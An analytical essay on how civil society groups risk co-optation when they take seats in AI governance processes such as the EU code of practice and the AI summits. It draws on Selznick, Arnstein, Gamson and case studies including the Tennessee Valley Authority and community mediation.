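# Co-optation risk when civil society joins official AI governance processes

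## What is co-optation, and what kinds of seat does civil society hold in AI governance?

Co-optation happens when an institution takes critics into its own process and gains their acceptance, or at least their silence, without giving up the decisions they object to. Sociologists have used the term roughly this way since the 1940s, mostly about public agencies and protest movements. It matters in AI governance (the laws, codes, declarations and company rules that guide how people build and use AI) because the bodies that write these rules now regularly invite outside groups to take part. Host governments invite rights organisations to AI summits. The European Commission opened the drafting of a code for AI companies to some 1,000 participants (Euronews, 2025). Companies recruit outside advisers, and the United Nations has set up expert panels.

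These invitations pose a dilemma for civil society groups. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a participant who helped draft the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document on how companies that develop models like those behind chatbots can comply with the EU's AI Act. The participant, who spoke anonymously to two groups that track corporate lobbying, said officials would "get to rubber stamp it" if civil society kept engaging, but the code's minimum standards might drop if civil society left.

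The first half of that dilemma is a claim about legitimation, that the presence of critics makes other people more willing to accept the result. The second half is a claim about influence, that critics who take part stop the text from getting worse. The choice is hard because both claims can be true at once. They are also hard to check, since nobody can read the code that the opposite decision would have produced.

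### Who counts as civil society

Civil society means organisations independent of the state and business, such as rights groups, unions, consumer bodies and public-interest research institutes. Article 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation that took part in the EU drafting, clearly fits this definition, but some other organisations are much harder to classify.

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) sorts the participants into industry, civil society and academia, and *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) adds rightsholders as a fourth group. Both schemes place a university department outside civil society, though an independent institute with the same expertise and much the same opinions could fall inside it. Authors' organisations are also hard to classify, because they defend both a public interest in culture and their members'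 income. But unions defend their members' income too, and few people would exclude them from civil society.

Company money causes the sharpest disputes. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, belonged to the consortium that the Commission hired to support the drafting of the code. The think tank's corporate members included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon's cloud business. According to the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, members paid between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and received access to task forces and a say in research priorities. The watchdog presents this as a conflict of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom it consulted, said such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict, though they could compromise the contractors' interests.

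That seems right, and it applies to think tanks generally. Because of how they are funded, an organiser who wants a friendly civil society representative can probably find one, though funding doesn't prove that an institute repeats its funders' views. You therefore learn little from counting civil society seats until you know who holds them.

### Formal and informal co-optation

The American sociologist Philip Selznick gave co-optation its standard meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and ran farm programmes. He defined it as an organisation absorbing new people into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. According to the dictionary entry *co-optation* on Encyclopedia.com, such people are usually chosen for their elite status, specialist knowledge, or ability to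 threaten something the organisation is committed to. An AI research institute might be chosen for its knowledge, and a large consumer federation for the threat it could pose.

Selznick distinguished two forms of co-optation. In *formal* co-optation, the institution creates public positions for outsiders because it needs to look legitimate or wants an orderly channel to the people it affects. The outsiders appear to share power and take on some responsibility for the results, but the institution keeps the actual power. In *informal* co-optation, the institution gives real influence to someone strong enough to hurt it. It usually does this quietly, because admitting it would damage its claim to serve everybody. Selznick found informal co-optation in the Authority's dealings with established farm interests.

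People who complain of co-optation in AI governance nearly always mean the formal kind, but the informal kind also matters because it can involve companies. A voluntary code has little effect if the companies refuse to sign it. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials therefore wanted to give the companies "enough to get them to sign". If this participant read the officials' motives correctly, officials offered rights groups formal co-optation and companies informal co-optation in the same process, and only the companies could expect their involvement to change the text.

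### Arnstein's ladder

Selznick wrote from the institution's perspective, while Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in US urban programmes, examined the same process from the perspective of the people invited to take part. Her 1969 article "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" ranks forms of participation on eight rungs, according to how much power citizens gain.

At the bottom are *manipulation* and *therapy*, where organisers set out to educate or "cure" the participants and have no plan to hear them. Above these come three rungs that Arnstein called tokenism:

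- *Informing*: officials tell people about plans and their rights, with no channel for a reply that counts.
- *Consultation*: officials ask for views, through surveys or hearings, and promise nothing about what they will do with the answers.
- *Placation*: officials put a few hand-picked people on a board, where they can advise but the established powers can outvote or ignore them.

The top three rungs are *partnership*, where participants can bargain with officials; *delegated power*, where they make most of the decisions; and *citizen control*, where they run the programme. The most relevant rung for AI advisory boards is placation. It feels much higher than consultation because participants have titles, meetings and access to senior people, but the final decision stays with whoever held it before.

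*Stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, reports a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives. The vast majority consulted communities on narrow details of implementation, and the essay places the field mostly on the rungs of informing and consultation. These projects designed particular AI systems, so the finding may not hold for treaties and codes. The essay also draws on fieldwork in Kenya, Malawi and the Philippines, where even highly participatory projects tended to dissolve at launch and control went back to whoever built or commissioned the system. That pattern probably does apply to treaties and codes, and a group that judges a seat only by the quality of the meetings will miss this loss of control.

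The ladder assumes that a higher rung is better, which isn't obvious for a campaigning organisation. A group that helps to write a code and has a real veto over it is also responsible for its failures, so some groups may sensibly prefer only to be consulted and stay free to attack the result.

Tokenism also differs from co-optation, though people often use the words interchangeably. Tokenism means that a process gives its participants little power, while co-optation concerns what the institution gets out of them. Participants in a token process may recognize how little power they have and protest loudly, in which case the institution has gained nothing. A group can also be co-opted without any obvious tokenism if it holds real power over a small question but goes quiet about a large one.

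### Gamson's four outcomes

How often do challengers end up with acceptance and nothing else? The sociologist William Gamson offered the best-known attempt at an answer in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He traced the careers of 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945, and asked two things about each. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, sets them out. Did the group's opponent come to accept it as a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests? And did the people the group spoke for gain new advantages, during the challenge or in its aftermath? Two yes-or-no questions give four outcomes, with this many groups in each:

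| | Gained new advantages | Gained none to speak of |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponent accepted the group** | Full response: 20 | Co-optation: 5 |
| **Opponent did not accept it** | Preemption: 6 | Collapse: 22 |

In preemption, the opponent concedes some of what the group wanted but refuses to deal with the group. The left-hand column adds up to 26 of 53 groups, which matches the 49 percent that the sociologist Abigail Fuller reports won most or all of the advantages they sought.

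Co-optation was the rarest outcome in Gamson's sample. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, only five gained nothing else. I would be cautious about taking encouragement from this when weighing up an invitation, because the sample included many trade unions, which critics summarised by Giugni objected to. An employer who recognises a union normally has to bargain with it afterwards, and the union can strike. A government that invites a digital rights group to a summit takes on no such obligation. Acceptance was therefore worth more to many of Gamson's groups than a seat is to most civil society groups working on AI today.

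Gamson's book also offers weaker evidence on co-optation than its fame suggests. It has only five cases of co-optation, and as Giugni notes, Gamson hardly used the four-way scheme in the statistics, which treat acceptance and new advantages separately. *Was It Worth the Effort?* (Giugni 1998) reports that most later reanalyses of the data at least partly confirmed the main findings, including that unified groups did better than divided ones. But the sociologist Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success, and that broad national crises mattered far more. None of these findings show how a group can avoid being co-opted.

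Two ambiguities in the scheme matter for AI. The first is what counts as a gain. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* lists inclusion in decision-making as an achievement in its own right, and gives the example of homeless people's movements that demanded places on city committees. The chapter also describes the Townsend Movement, which campaigned from 1934 for a pension of $200 a month for older Americans. It never won that pension, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935. Whether that counts as failure depends on whether you judge the outcome by the movement's own proposal or by what the people it was for received.

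The term is also ambiguous about who accepts whom. In Gamson's scheme, the opponent accepts the group. When AI campaigners complain of co-optation, they mean that the group accepts the opponent's outcome or stops objecting to it. The two often occur together, but a group can hold a recognised seat, win nothing, and keep denouncing the result. Such a group is co-opted under Gamson's scheme, though most campaigners would not call it that.

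### Four kinds of seat

Official AI processes offer civil society four main kinds of seat. They differ in who controls each stage, including agenda-setting, which means deciding before debate begins which questions and options will be considered.

| Seat | Who appoints | Who sets the agenda | Who decides | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit invitation | The host government | The host, in talks with other governments | Governments, each choosing whether to sign | The declaration and its signatories; little of the negotiation |
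| Drafting group (the EU code) | The EU's AI Office admits organisations; the Commission appoints expert chairs | The chairs and the AI Office | The chairs on wording; the Commission and member states on approval | Successive drafts and the final code; not the record of every meeting |
| Company advisory board | The company | Usually the company | The company | Whatever the company agrees to release |
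| Government or UN panel | A minister or president; at the UN, the Secretary-General or General Assembly | The appointing body, through the panel's mandate | The government, or UN member states | Usually a report; a formal reply is optional |

In every row, the institution that issued the invitation, or the governments behind it, keeps the decision. That puts all four at placation or below on Arnstein's ladder, at least by default. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, is one partial exception because it can bind Meta on individual posts, though its policy recommendations are only advice.

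Members of a drafting group can compare successive drafts to see whether anything they asked for was included, while a summit guest may never see a draft. Control over the agenda is easiest to observe at summits, where each host picks the theme. Britain called its 2023 meeting the AI Safety Summit, and France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Government panels sometimes have to follow outside rules. In the United States, a 1972 law requires federal advisory committees to have fairly balanced membership and, in most cases, open meetings. Company boards have no equivalent rules, so members depend on the company to tell them what it did with their advice.

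A table of formal powers also doesn't show whether a group can use its seat. According to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some groups welcomed the openness of the EU drafting but found its pace and the technical knowledge it demanded a barrier.

### Compromise, exclusion and persuasion

Losing an argument or settling for half inside a process is not co-optation. In an ordinary compromise, the institution also gives up something the group can point to, but whether it has done so can depend on the baseline. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told Corporate Europe Observatory that the EU's arrangements "could be seen as a compromise" because the Commission let civil society in, which the AI Act did not require, and gave the companies direct access. Civil society gained relative to the law's minimum, but looks rather worse off relative to what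 the companies got.

A group excluded from a process can't influence it from inside, but the institution can't use the group's name for credibility either. A group is both excluded and co-opted when it has a seat in the large plenary but officials make the decision in a smaller meeting.

Open dissent by participants is harder to classify. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) is a joint letter from civil society participants in the EU process to the Commission's Executive Vice-President, Henna Virkkunen. The signatories acknowledged the chairs' efforts but objected that the third draft of the code had moved risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images into an appendix of voluntary measures. They were losing on these points but objected openly, so the usual charge of co-optation doesn't fit them, even if their participation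 still made the code look more respectable to others.

Persuasion on the merits is the hardest to tell apart from co-optation, because in both cases outsiders may see only that a critic joined and became milder. Suppose a group has demanded a particular safety test, and engineers show it that the test does not measure what the group thought. The group is then right to drop the demand. Outsiders can more easily recognize this as persuasion if the group publishes its reasons and allies without a seat find them convincing. An unexplained change of position shortly after a grant or a second invitation is more suspicious, but it does not prove co-optation, because the timing may be a coincidence.

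## How can a seat weaken the group that takes it?

A seat can weaken a group in at least seven ways, most of which can happen even when the organiser acts in good faith. An outsider could look for a sign of each, usually by comparing the group's behaviour before and after it joined. The signs are suggestive at best, because groups also change when they get a new director or lose a grant. It helps to compare the group with similar ones that had no seat over the same period.

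### Borrowed approval and missing agenda items

When an organiser publishes a list of participants, some readers will take it for a list of supporters, though a group on it may have done nothing except attend. Opponents of the outcome then find it harder to argue that nobody consulted the public, because the organiser can point to a well-known rights group that took part. Experimenters have tested how far the public draws this inference, but an organiser who believes that people draw it already has a reason to invite the group.

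The sign of co-optation is a gap between how the organiser describes the group's role and what the group has published. If a ministry announces that it developed a text "with" an organisation whose written comments opposed the main provisions, the ministry is claiming approval it never received. It is a stronger sign if the ministry keeps making the claim after the group complains.

An organiser can also weaken a group by choosing which questions to discuss. Suppose a union wants governments to ban software that claims to read workers' emotions, and officials offer it a place in a working group on transparency rules for such software. Its staff argue for clearer notices to workers and win some. The final report records broad agreement on transparency. Nobody ever put the ban to a vote, and the union has spent a year improving the conditions under which employers may use software it wanted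 to ban. A group can detect this by writing down its main demand before it joins, then searching the agendas and drafts for it. Officials who reject a demand after a debate usually leave written counterarguments, which will be missing if they kept the demand off the agenda.

Sometimes a demand keeps its name but changes its meaning by the time it reaches the agenda. *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective* (Striedinger, 2016) describes an example from EU gender policy. Feminist movements had criticised the unequal division of care work and wanted men to do their share. Policymakers took up the theme of work and family, but mainly to keep family duties from interfering with women's job performance. A keyword search would miss this kind of change. Detecting it requires comparing what the demand and the final text would each make people do.

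### Confidentiality and staff time

A seat can make it harder for a group to campaign, because organisers often show participants early drafts on condition that they keep them confidential. Campaigners need specifics, such as which clause was weakened and when the deciding meeting takes place. A group with a seat may know these details but be unable to publish them or share them with allies outside the process. By the time the text is published, officials may regard it as settled.

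If a confidentiality agreement is keeping a group quiet, you'd expect its public output on the subject under discussion to fall between the time it joins and the document's publication, while its output on other subjects stays level. The effect depends heavily on the agreement's wording. Companies have fair reasons to keep security weaknesses out of the press. A rule limited to those details still lets a member say publicly that it disagrees with the draft, but a rule covering all discussions doesn't.

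Meetings can weaken a group even if they are all public, because they take up staff time. If a group has three policy staff and one of them spends two days a week on an official process, that uses about 13% of the group's policy time. For a company with forty policy staff, the same two days are 1%. The small group will probably cut whatever has no deadline, which tends to be research, press work and contact with the people it speaks for. That work also earned the group the reputation that made it worth inviting. The sign of this damage is work the group has stopped doing, which its staff can usually list if asked.

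Paying groups to attend would ease the shortage, but it creates a risk of co-optation. *Ambivalent Agents*, a 2025 study of English civil society groups that work on social mobility, traces co-optation to dependence on funding, delivery driven by metrics, and professionalised governance. An organiser who pays a group's salaries can influence all three without asking it to change a position. Payment from a source the organiser doesn't control would avoid most of this risk, but that funding would have to be found.

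### Splits, softer statements and changed minds

Organisers tend to invite groups that accept the basic premise of the process. A meeting on how to deploy facial recognition responsibly has an obvious place for groups that want safeguards, but not for groups that want a ban. The invited groups then have to show that they are constructive, the others accuse them of selling out, and both spend effort on the quarrel. The organiser can treat the invited groups as the voice of civil society and the rest as unreasonable. International organisations that admitted critics have often divided movements in this way, and parts of those movements became more radical.

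Joint letters are a good place to look for a split. If organisations that used to sign together stop doing so soon after some of them receive invitations, the invitations are a plausible cause. A split may not weaken the movement, since a radical group outside the process can make a moderate group's demands look modest by comparison. But the accusation of co-optation can itself divide a movement. Striedinger criticises accounts that contrast "good" with "bad" feminism because they set people working for the same end against each other. Campaigners should probably have better evidence than an ally's attendance before they accuse it of selling out.

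A group may also soften its public statements because it fears losing access, even if the organiser never threatens it. For example, a group's seat might come up for renewal every year, and its director might have told funders how valuable the seat is. Staff would then think about the renewal each time they drafted a press release, and might change "unacceptable" to "disappointing" or criticise "the sector" instead of naming a company. Each edit would be small and have some tactical justification, but after two years the group would sound quite different.

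Comparing a group's statements with those of an ally that has no seat would reveal some of this softening. A change in the group's tone after it leaves is a better sign. If its language hardens within weeks of its departure, although the policy has not changed, fear of losing access is a good explanation for its earlier mildness.

The last mechanism is a sincere change of view. Members who spend months with officials learn about their legal limits and their quarrels with other departments. They start to use the officials' vocabulary, and then to share their view of what is unrealistic. These members say the same things in private as in public, whereas members who fear losing access will often admit in private that they still support the old demand.

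A sincere member who becomes milder about the organiser may have learned something. One way to check is to see whether they have also become milder about it on subjects the process never covered. If they have, without any new evidence on those subjects, familiarity probably explains the change better than argument does.

### Community mediation and the courts

These mechanisms can build on each other over many years, and the best-known case is community mediation in the United States, where trained local people help neighbours, families or tenants and landlords reach their own agreement without a judge. *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005) describes how the movement arose in the late 1970s as an alternative to formal justice, which its founders considered expensive, slow and unresponsive. They also valued volunteering, social justice and local control over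 how people resolve conflicts.

Over the next 25 years the movement worked ever more closely with the court system it had set out to bypass. Coy and Hedeen divide this process into four stages, each with several steps, and describe co-optation as having degrees and dimensions. On this view, co-optation happens gradually, as activists make a series of decisions about their working relationship with the courts. Many of these decisions are reasonable at the time, and each changes the options for the next. A movement can also give up a lot in one dimension, such as control over cases, and little in another, such as its use of volunteers.

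Early mediation programmes relied on people who chose to come, but according to *Coercion and Self-Determination in Court-Connected Mediation* (2005), many courts now require litigants to try mediation before they can proceed. In principle, the parties may still leave without a settlement, but this isn't always true in practice. Courts had taken over the movement's technique and used it for their own purpose of managing their caseload. A mediation centre that depends on a court for its cases also has a reason to soften its public criticism of that court.

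This case looks like co-optation or success depending on which of the founders' aims you put first. If the main aim was for people to have access to mediation, the movement won a great deal. *The Evolution and Evaluation of Community Mediation* (2004) reports an estimate of 100,000 conflicts a year, handled mostly by highly trained volunteers, and the movement probably would not have reached so many people if it had refused to deal with judges. It won much less if the main aim was for communities to control their own disputes.

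The stage model comes from one movement, and Coy and Hedeen say only that scholars of other movements may find all or part of it useful. It probably fits standing bodies, such as a company's advisory board, better than a two-day summit, because its steps take time. The closest parallel in AI would be a method that civil society groups proposed and institutions adopted, such as an assessment of a system's effects on human rights. Officials could use a group's method everywhere and still give the group no say over when they use it or whether a bad result stops anything.

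### How farm interests changed the Tennessee Valley Authority

In the mediation case, the movement changed when the institution absorbed it. Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority found that the outsiders changed the institution instead.

Congress created the Authority in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and develop a poor region spanning seven southern states. It had powerful enemies from the start, including private electricity companies that fought it in court. Its leaders adopted what they called a grass-roots approach, working through the region's existing institutions to avoid looking like an occupying force from Washington. Selznick studied the agency at first hand in the early 1940s to learn how this policy affected it.

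This mattered most in agriculture. One of the three directors, Harcourt Morgan, had been president of the University of Tennessee and knew the region's farm establishment well. According to Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA*, he was reluctant to support aid for tenant farmers, smallholders and black residents if it risked a hostile reaction from large landowners and white racists. Under his influence, the Authority handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, whose agents advised farmers in every county. The Authority supplied money and fertiliser, and college staff ran the demonstrations on farms. The extension services had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had most of the influence.

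The Authority got what it needed from the bargain. It gained local allies who could defend it in Congress, which protected the electricity programme that many of its leaders cared about more. But the farm interests now had friends inside the agency, in its own agricultural departments, and Selznick traced several changes of policy to them:

- The Authority had at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use. The agricultural staff objected to this, and it moved towards buying as little as it could, so that private owners kept more of the shoreline and the rise in its value.
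- It sided with the extension services against other federal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which helped poor farmers and tenants.
- It ran the farm programme through white colleges and left the black colleges out, so black farmers got little from it.

An agency that reformers had founded to transform the region thus ended up defending part of its existing order. Many ordinary farmers, by contrast, helped to carry out the fertiliser programme through local associations but gained little control over policy. In Selznick's terms, the farm lobby was co-opted informally and these farmers formally.

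Selznick had a general explanation for why an institution has to give something up when it absorbs a group. According to Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, he thought that leaders can never rely on formal authority alone. They need consent, and to win it they make concessions and commitments that then limit what they can do. In a stable organisation, control and consent become inseparable. On this theory, how much an institution concedes for a group's support depends on how badly it needs that support. The colleges could demand a lot because they had staff in every county and the Authority would have struggled to replace them.

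Few civil society groups in AI governance are hard to replace. A government can usually find another digital rights organisation, but it can't find another company that has trained the model it wants to regulate. A group with rare technical skills might still reshape an agency's policy on a narrow question.

Later scholars have read the story differently. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) describes Selznick's co-optation as a "pernicious" method by which leaders invite others to share power while reproducing entrenched power and signaling legitimacy. That description fits the farmers' associations well. It fits the colleges only if the entrenched power belonged to the landowners, because the Authority's leaders did give something up. Colignon's *Power Plays*, a historical reanalysis of the Authority, emphasizes New Deal conflicts, policy networks and "ruthless domination".

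Harcourt Morgan's role gives this conflict-based reading some support. If a director already wanted a cautious farm policy, the colleges may have helped one faction of the Authority's leadership beat the others rather than converted the Authority as a whole. The same could happen in an AI process, so when a company or rights group seems to have changed an agency's policy from inside, it is worth checking whether some officials already wanted the change and chose outside partners who would support it.

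### Can participants stay independent?

In *Reasons of Power* (2016), Markus Holdo, a political scientist at Lund University, studies participatory budgeting, in which residents help decide how a city spends part of its money. He accepts that governments often co-opt the participants, but thinks researchers have paid too little attention to cases where co-optation doesn't happen. Other researchers had explained these cases by pointing to the ideology of the politicians in charge or the strength of the movements that demanded participation. Holdo adds that politicians may have their own interest in keeping participants independent.

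Holdo and Bengtsson argue in *Non-Cooptation as Strategy* that challengers absorbed by an institution can no longer appear credible and independent, so they lose their legitimacy and become politically irrelevant. A government that invites a respected critic for their credibility destroys that credibility by turning them into a mouthpiece. A far-sighted government will therefore let the critic stay independent.

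This is a good argument, but it depends on the audience being able to tell whether participants are independent. The organiser needs participants to *look* independent, and if journalists can't see inside the process, a quiet and dependent critic may look independent for years. The argument also works better where the organiser has to deal with the same people again. A city government that cheats its residents on this year's budget has to face them next year, whereas a government that hosts a single AI summit passes the event on to another country and may never need those guests again.

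Holdo's later work, *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism* (2024), considers whether to join a flawed system or stay out of it. Drawing partly on research in Rosario, Argentina, Holdo argues that the design of a participatory body matters less than whether people use it to renegotiate what democracy means in practice. A group with a seat on an AI governance body could do something like this by spending its first meetings on who sets the agenda. Design still limits how far the group can go, because a member bound to secrecy can't easily bring the public into the argument.

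Striedinger's own research gives the idea some support. She studied gender equality work at four Austrian universities after a 2002 reform brought in business-style management. At first the material looked like co-optation, because universities justified equality by its benefits for their image and competitiveness, and equality staff had to fit their work into targets and audits. But the law also came to require a 50% quota for women in all decision-making bodies, and it gave equal treatment commissions a part in every decision procedure. In long interviews, the equality staff showed that they were well aware of the risks in their work. Some used management tools for their own ends. For example, they put training against biased evaluations into leadership programmes and presented it as a way to select better staff.

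AI groups can draw only limited lessons from the Austrian commissions. People who work inside an institution have an incentive to describe their compromises as clever subversion, so the legal changes, which anyone can check, are better evidence than their testimony. The commissions also had a statutory right to take part in decisions, and almost no civil society adviser on AI has anything comparable.

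A simpler argument for joining is that insiders know more and know it sooner. They learn which officials are undecided and which company objections are serious. They can also supply wording when officials are short of time and tend to use whatever text is ready. Outsiders mostly comment on drafts after the main choices are settled. The advantage is largest for groups with lawyers and engineers who can produce usable text quickly, so it helps small groups less than large ones.

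Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025) argue in *Civil Society* that governments depend on AI companies for expertise at every step of policymaking, and that competition tempts states to side with those companies. Adding a new player can move the existing players out of an outcome that is bad for all of them, and Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro want civil society to be that new player. This only works if the new player can change what the others stand to gain or lose. An adviser without a vote has to do that by providing information or causing embarrassment. Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro seem to recognise the difficulty, because they also call for lasting funding to protect civil society's independence.

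Their historical model is the Third Estate, the commoners' delegates whom Louis XVI summoned in 1789 to an assembly whose voting rules favoured the clergy and nobility. They credit its success to unity and engagement with the other orders. But the delegates succeeded by rejecting the terms under which they had been summoned. In June 1789 they declared themselves a National Assembly and invited the other orders to join. The example supports defying the organiser's rules at least as strongly as it supports taking part.

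### Are AI participation bodies designed to neutralise scrutiny?

van Geuns (2025), in *Beyond the Façade*, takes a much darker view than Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro, in the same series of essays around the Paris AI summit. He argues that ethics boards, roundtables and public forums simulate inclusion while their organisers keep complete control. They fund advisory councils and reserve the right to ignore them, or convene panels of ethicists and disband them when the scrutiny gets inconvenient. In his account this is no accident, because the whole system "has been designed to neutralize its bite".

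The formal powers behind each kind of seat strongly support the claim that organisers keep control. The claim about design is a claim about intentions, and the essay names no body and cites no document that would establish them. Advice could also be ignored because nobody at the organisation was responsible for acting on it, or because the deadline arrived before anyone did. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence that would differ depending on which is true.

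| Evidence | Design | Neglect | Lack of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning papers | Discuss how to contain or quiet critics | Barely mention what happens to advice | Plan a proper response that staff later cut |
| Advice the organiser ignores | Mostly advice that threatens its interests | No clear pattern | Mostly advice that came late or needed a lot of work |
| Reaction to a cheap improvement | Refuses it | Accepts it once somebody asks | Accepts it, or adopts it in the next round |
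| The next round | Keeps the limits or tightens them | Repeats the gaps unless somebody complains | Does better if the schedule is looser |

Planning papers would settle the matter most directly, but outsiders rarely see them without a leak or a lawsuit. It's easier to see which advice officials ignored, because many groups publish their submissions and can compare them with the final text. But advice that threatens an organiser's interests is often also laborious to carry out, so an overworked official might drop it just to save time. It's better to compare recommendations that need similar amounts of work but would inconvenience different people. If officials adopt a new reporting form that suits the companies and drop an equally simple one that doesn't, shortage of time can't be the reason.

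An organiser who cites a lack of time may have set the schedule, and may have found time for somebody else. The companies' direct access in the EU drafting shows that officials chose whom to hear, which a lack of time can't explain, though it doesn't prove that they intended to neutralise critics.

Organisers may also try many kinds of advisory body, keep the ones that cause little trouble and let the others lapse. After ten years most of the surviving bodies would be harmless, although nobody had planned it. Testing this would mean checking whether the bodies that disappeared had been more critical than the ones that lasted. Company boards, such as those at the Taser maker Axon and at OpenAI, are relevant, but a few famous cases can't establish a general pattern, since boards that quietly do useful work seldom make the news.

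van Geuns proposes a test of his own, which asks whether participation redistributed power, shifted decision-making authority or produced material changes. These are better questions than how many people attended. They measure effects, however, and a careless organiser would fail them just as a cynical one would. They also set a high bar, since an advisory group that got a dangerous clause removed from a law would have produced a material change without shifting any authority.

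A group deciding whether to stay needs to know whether the problem comes from neglect or design, because complaints can fix neglect. Asking the organiser to reply in writing to each recommendation can help the group tell which. Replying takes little effort, so an organiser who had merely overlooked the matter has no strong reason to refuse. Officials might still refuse for fear that their replies will be used in court, so the group should also ask the reason for any refusal.

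## What have civil society groups gained from AI summits and the UN dialogue?

Governments held four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and the United Nations began its own yearly meeting in July 2026. Civil society groups gained much more access over that period. Judging whether they also gained influence requires comparing what they asked for with what governments then published, though a match proves little if the host already wanted the same thing.

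### Bletchley, November 2023

Only about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the first summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The government had published the summit's five objectives two months earlier, and they mostly concerned the safety of "frontier" AI (the most capable models). The groups that accepted an invitation therefore had no say in the subject.

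Groups outside the summit objected first, in an open letter that more than 100 organisations and individuals sent to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on 30 October. Cantwell-Corn, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes them calling the summit "a closed door event" that marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The signatories, who included Amnesty International, Privacy International and several international union confederations, listed harms already happening, such as dismissal by algorithm and unfair profiling of loan applicants. They wanted the people most exposed to these harms to have a "powerful say and equal seat at the table" at the summit and in the work that followed.

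Twelve of the organisations and individuals who attended the summit then published their own statement, the *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (CDT, 2023). CDT, the Center for Democracy & Technology, is a US digital rights group and one of the signatories. Despite its title, the communique is dated 1 November, the day before the summit ended. The signatories called for enforceable regulation and said that companies could not be allowed to assess themselves. They also admitted that the organisers had invited only a small part of civil society, so theirs were "the perspectives of a limited few".

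Governments agreed to the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration, on the first day. The UK alone wrote the chair's summary, which came out on the second day.

| Demand | Who made it | What the governments agreed or recorded |
|---|---|---|
| An equal seat for affected communities | Open letter | The Declaration calls for sustained attention from governments, business, academia and civil society, but creates no seat |
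| Action on present harms | Both | The Declaration mentions fairness, accountability and rights; the chair's summary notes calls to tackle current harms with the same urgency as frontier risks |
| Binding rules, legal liability and sanctions | Communique | No commitment; the chair's summary notes that several participants expected voluntary promises to need a legal footing "in due course" |
| Testing independent of industry | Communique | Some governments and companies agreed to state-led testing of the next models before release |

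The closest match is on testing, but the communique can't have caused it, because the UK had announced its AI Safety Institute the week before. The communique also came too late to change the Declaration. It was more useful as a record of dissent, because anyone who later cited the signatories' attendance as approval would have had to account for their signed objection.

In PoliticsHome's *AI Summit's Bletchley Declaration does little to address tech harms*, Amnesty staff welcomed the Declaration's reference to protecting rights but called it lip service, since the text did not mention governments' duties under existing human rights law. They also wrote that no human rights groups were in the room. That is true only if "human rights groups" is defined narrowly, because the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, both signed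 as participants.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, signed both the letter and the communique. It criticised the summit as closed on Monday and attended on Wednesday. This was consistent, because it made the same criticisms as an attendee that it had made from outside.

The groups may have influenced the public debate more than the text. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) argue in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that a summit designed around existential risk provoked a heated debate about existing harms. The letter and the communique both encouraged that debate, and it's impossible to say which mattered more.

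### Seoul and Paris: from voluntary promises to public-interest AI

The second summit, which South Korea hosted in May 2024, is best known for the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises by AI companies. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* reports that civil society groups liked the emphasis on safety research but worried that narrow corporate interests dominated the field. They wanted the commitments to be mandatory, and they wanted tests of how AI systems affect people and institutions in real use.

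Civil society groups got neither. Deshmukh and colleagues warn that summits can legitimise voluntary regimes and so create an "illusion of progress" while companies carry on as before. The Seoul summit illustrates this risk, though a voluntary promise can still be useful if critics can hold a company to it.

France widened the agenda considerably at the Paris summit in February 2025, organising it around five work streams: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. It also set up a steering committee and working groups that included people from outside government. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes the impact of these bodies as variable and adds that access to the main summit remained restricted. Civil society groups could therefore contribute to the preparations without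 being admitted to the summit itself.

The Paris declaration was closer to what many groups wanted than anything from Bletchley or Seoul. The governments that signed it supported avoiding market concentration, making AI sustainable, and steering its effects on work in a positive direction. Before the summit, many groups had pressed for action on competition, arguing that public-interest AI would fail in a market rigged in favour of the largest companies. The declaration's wording on market concentration is probably the closest match between a civil society demand and a summit text in the series. But France had its own reasons to worry about a market that American companies dominated, so it may already have agreed with the groups.

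The US and UK refused to sign the summit's declaration, and its signatories took on no binding duties. Much of the politics around the summit favoured investment and lighter regulation. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced €109 billion of private investment in data centres and AI projects. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, promised to cut red tape. Shortly afterwards, the EU dropped a proposed directive that would have helped people harmed by AI to claim compensation. The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias from its remit. These decisions had causes beyond the summit, but they show how little the declaration constrained anyone.

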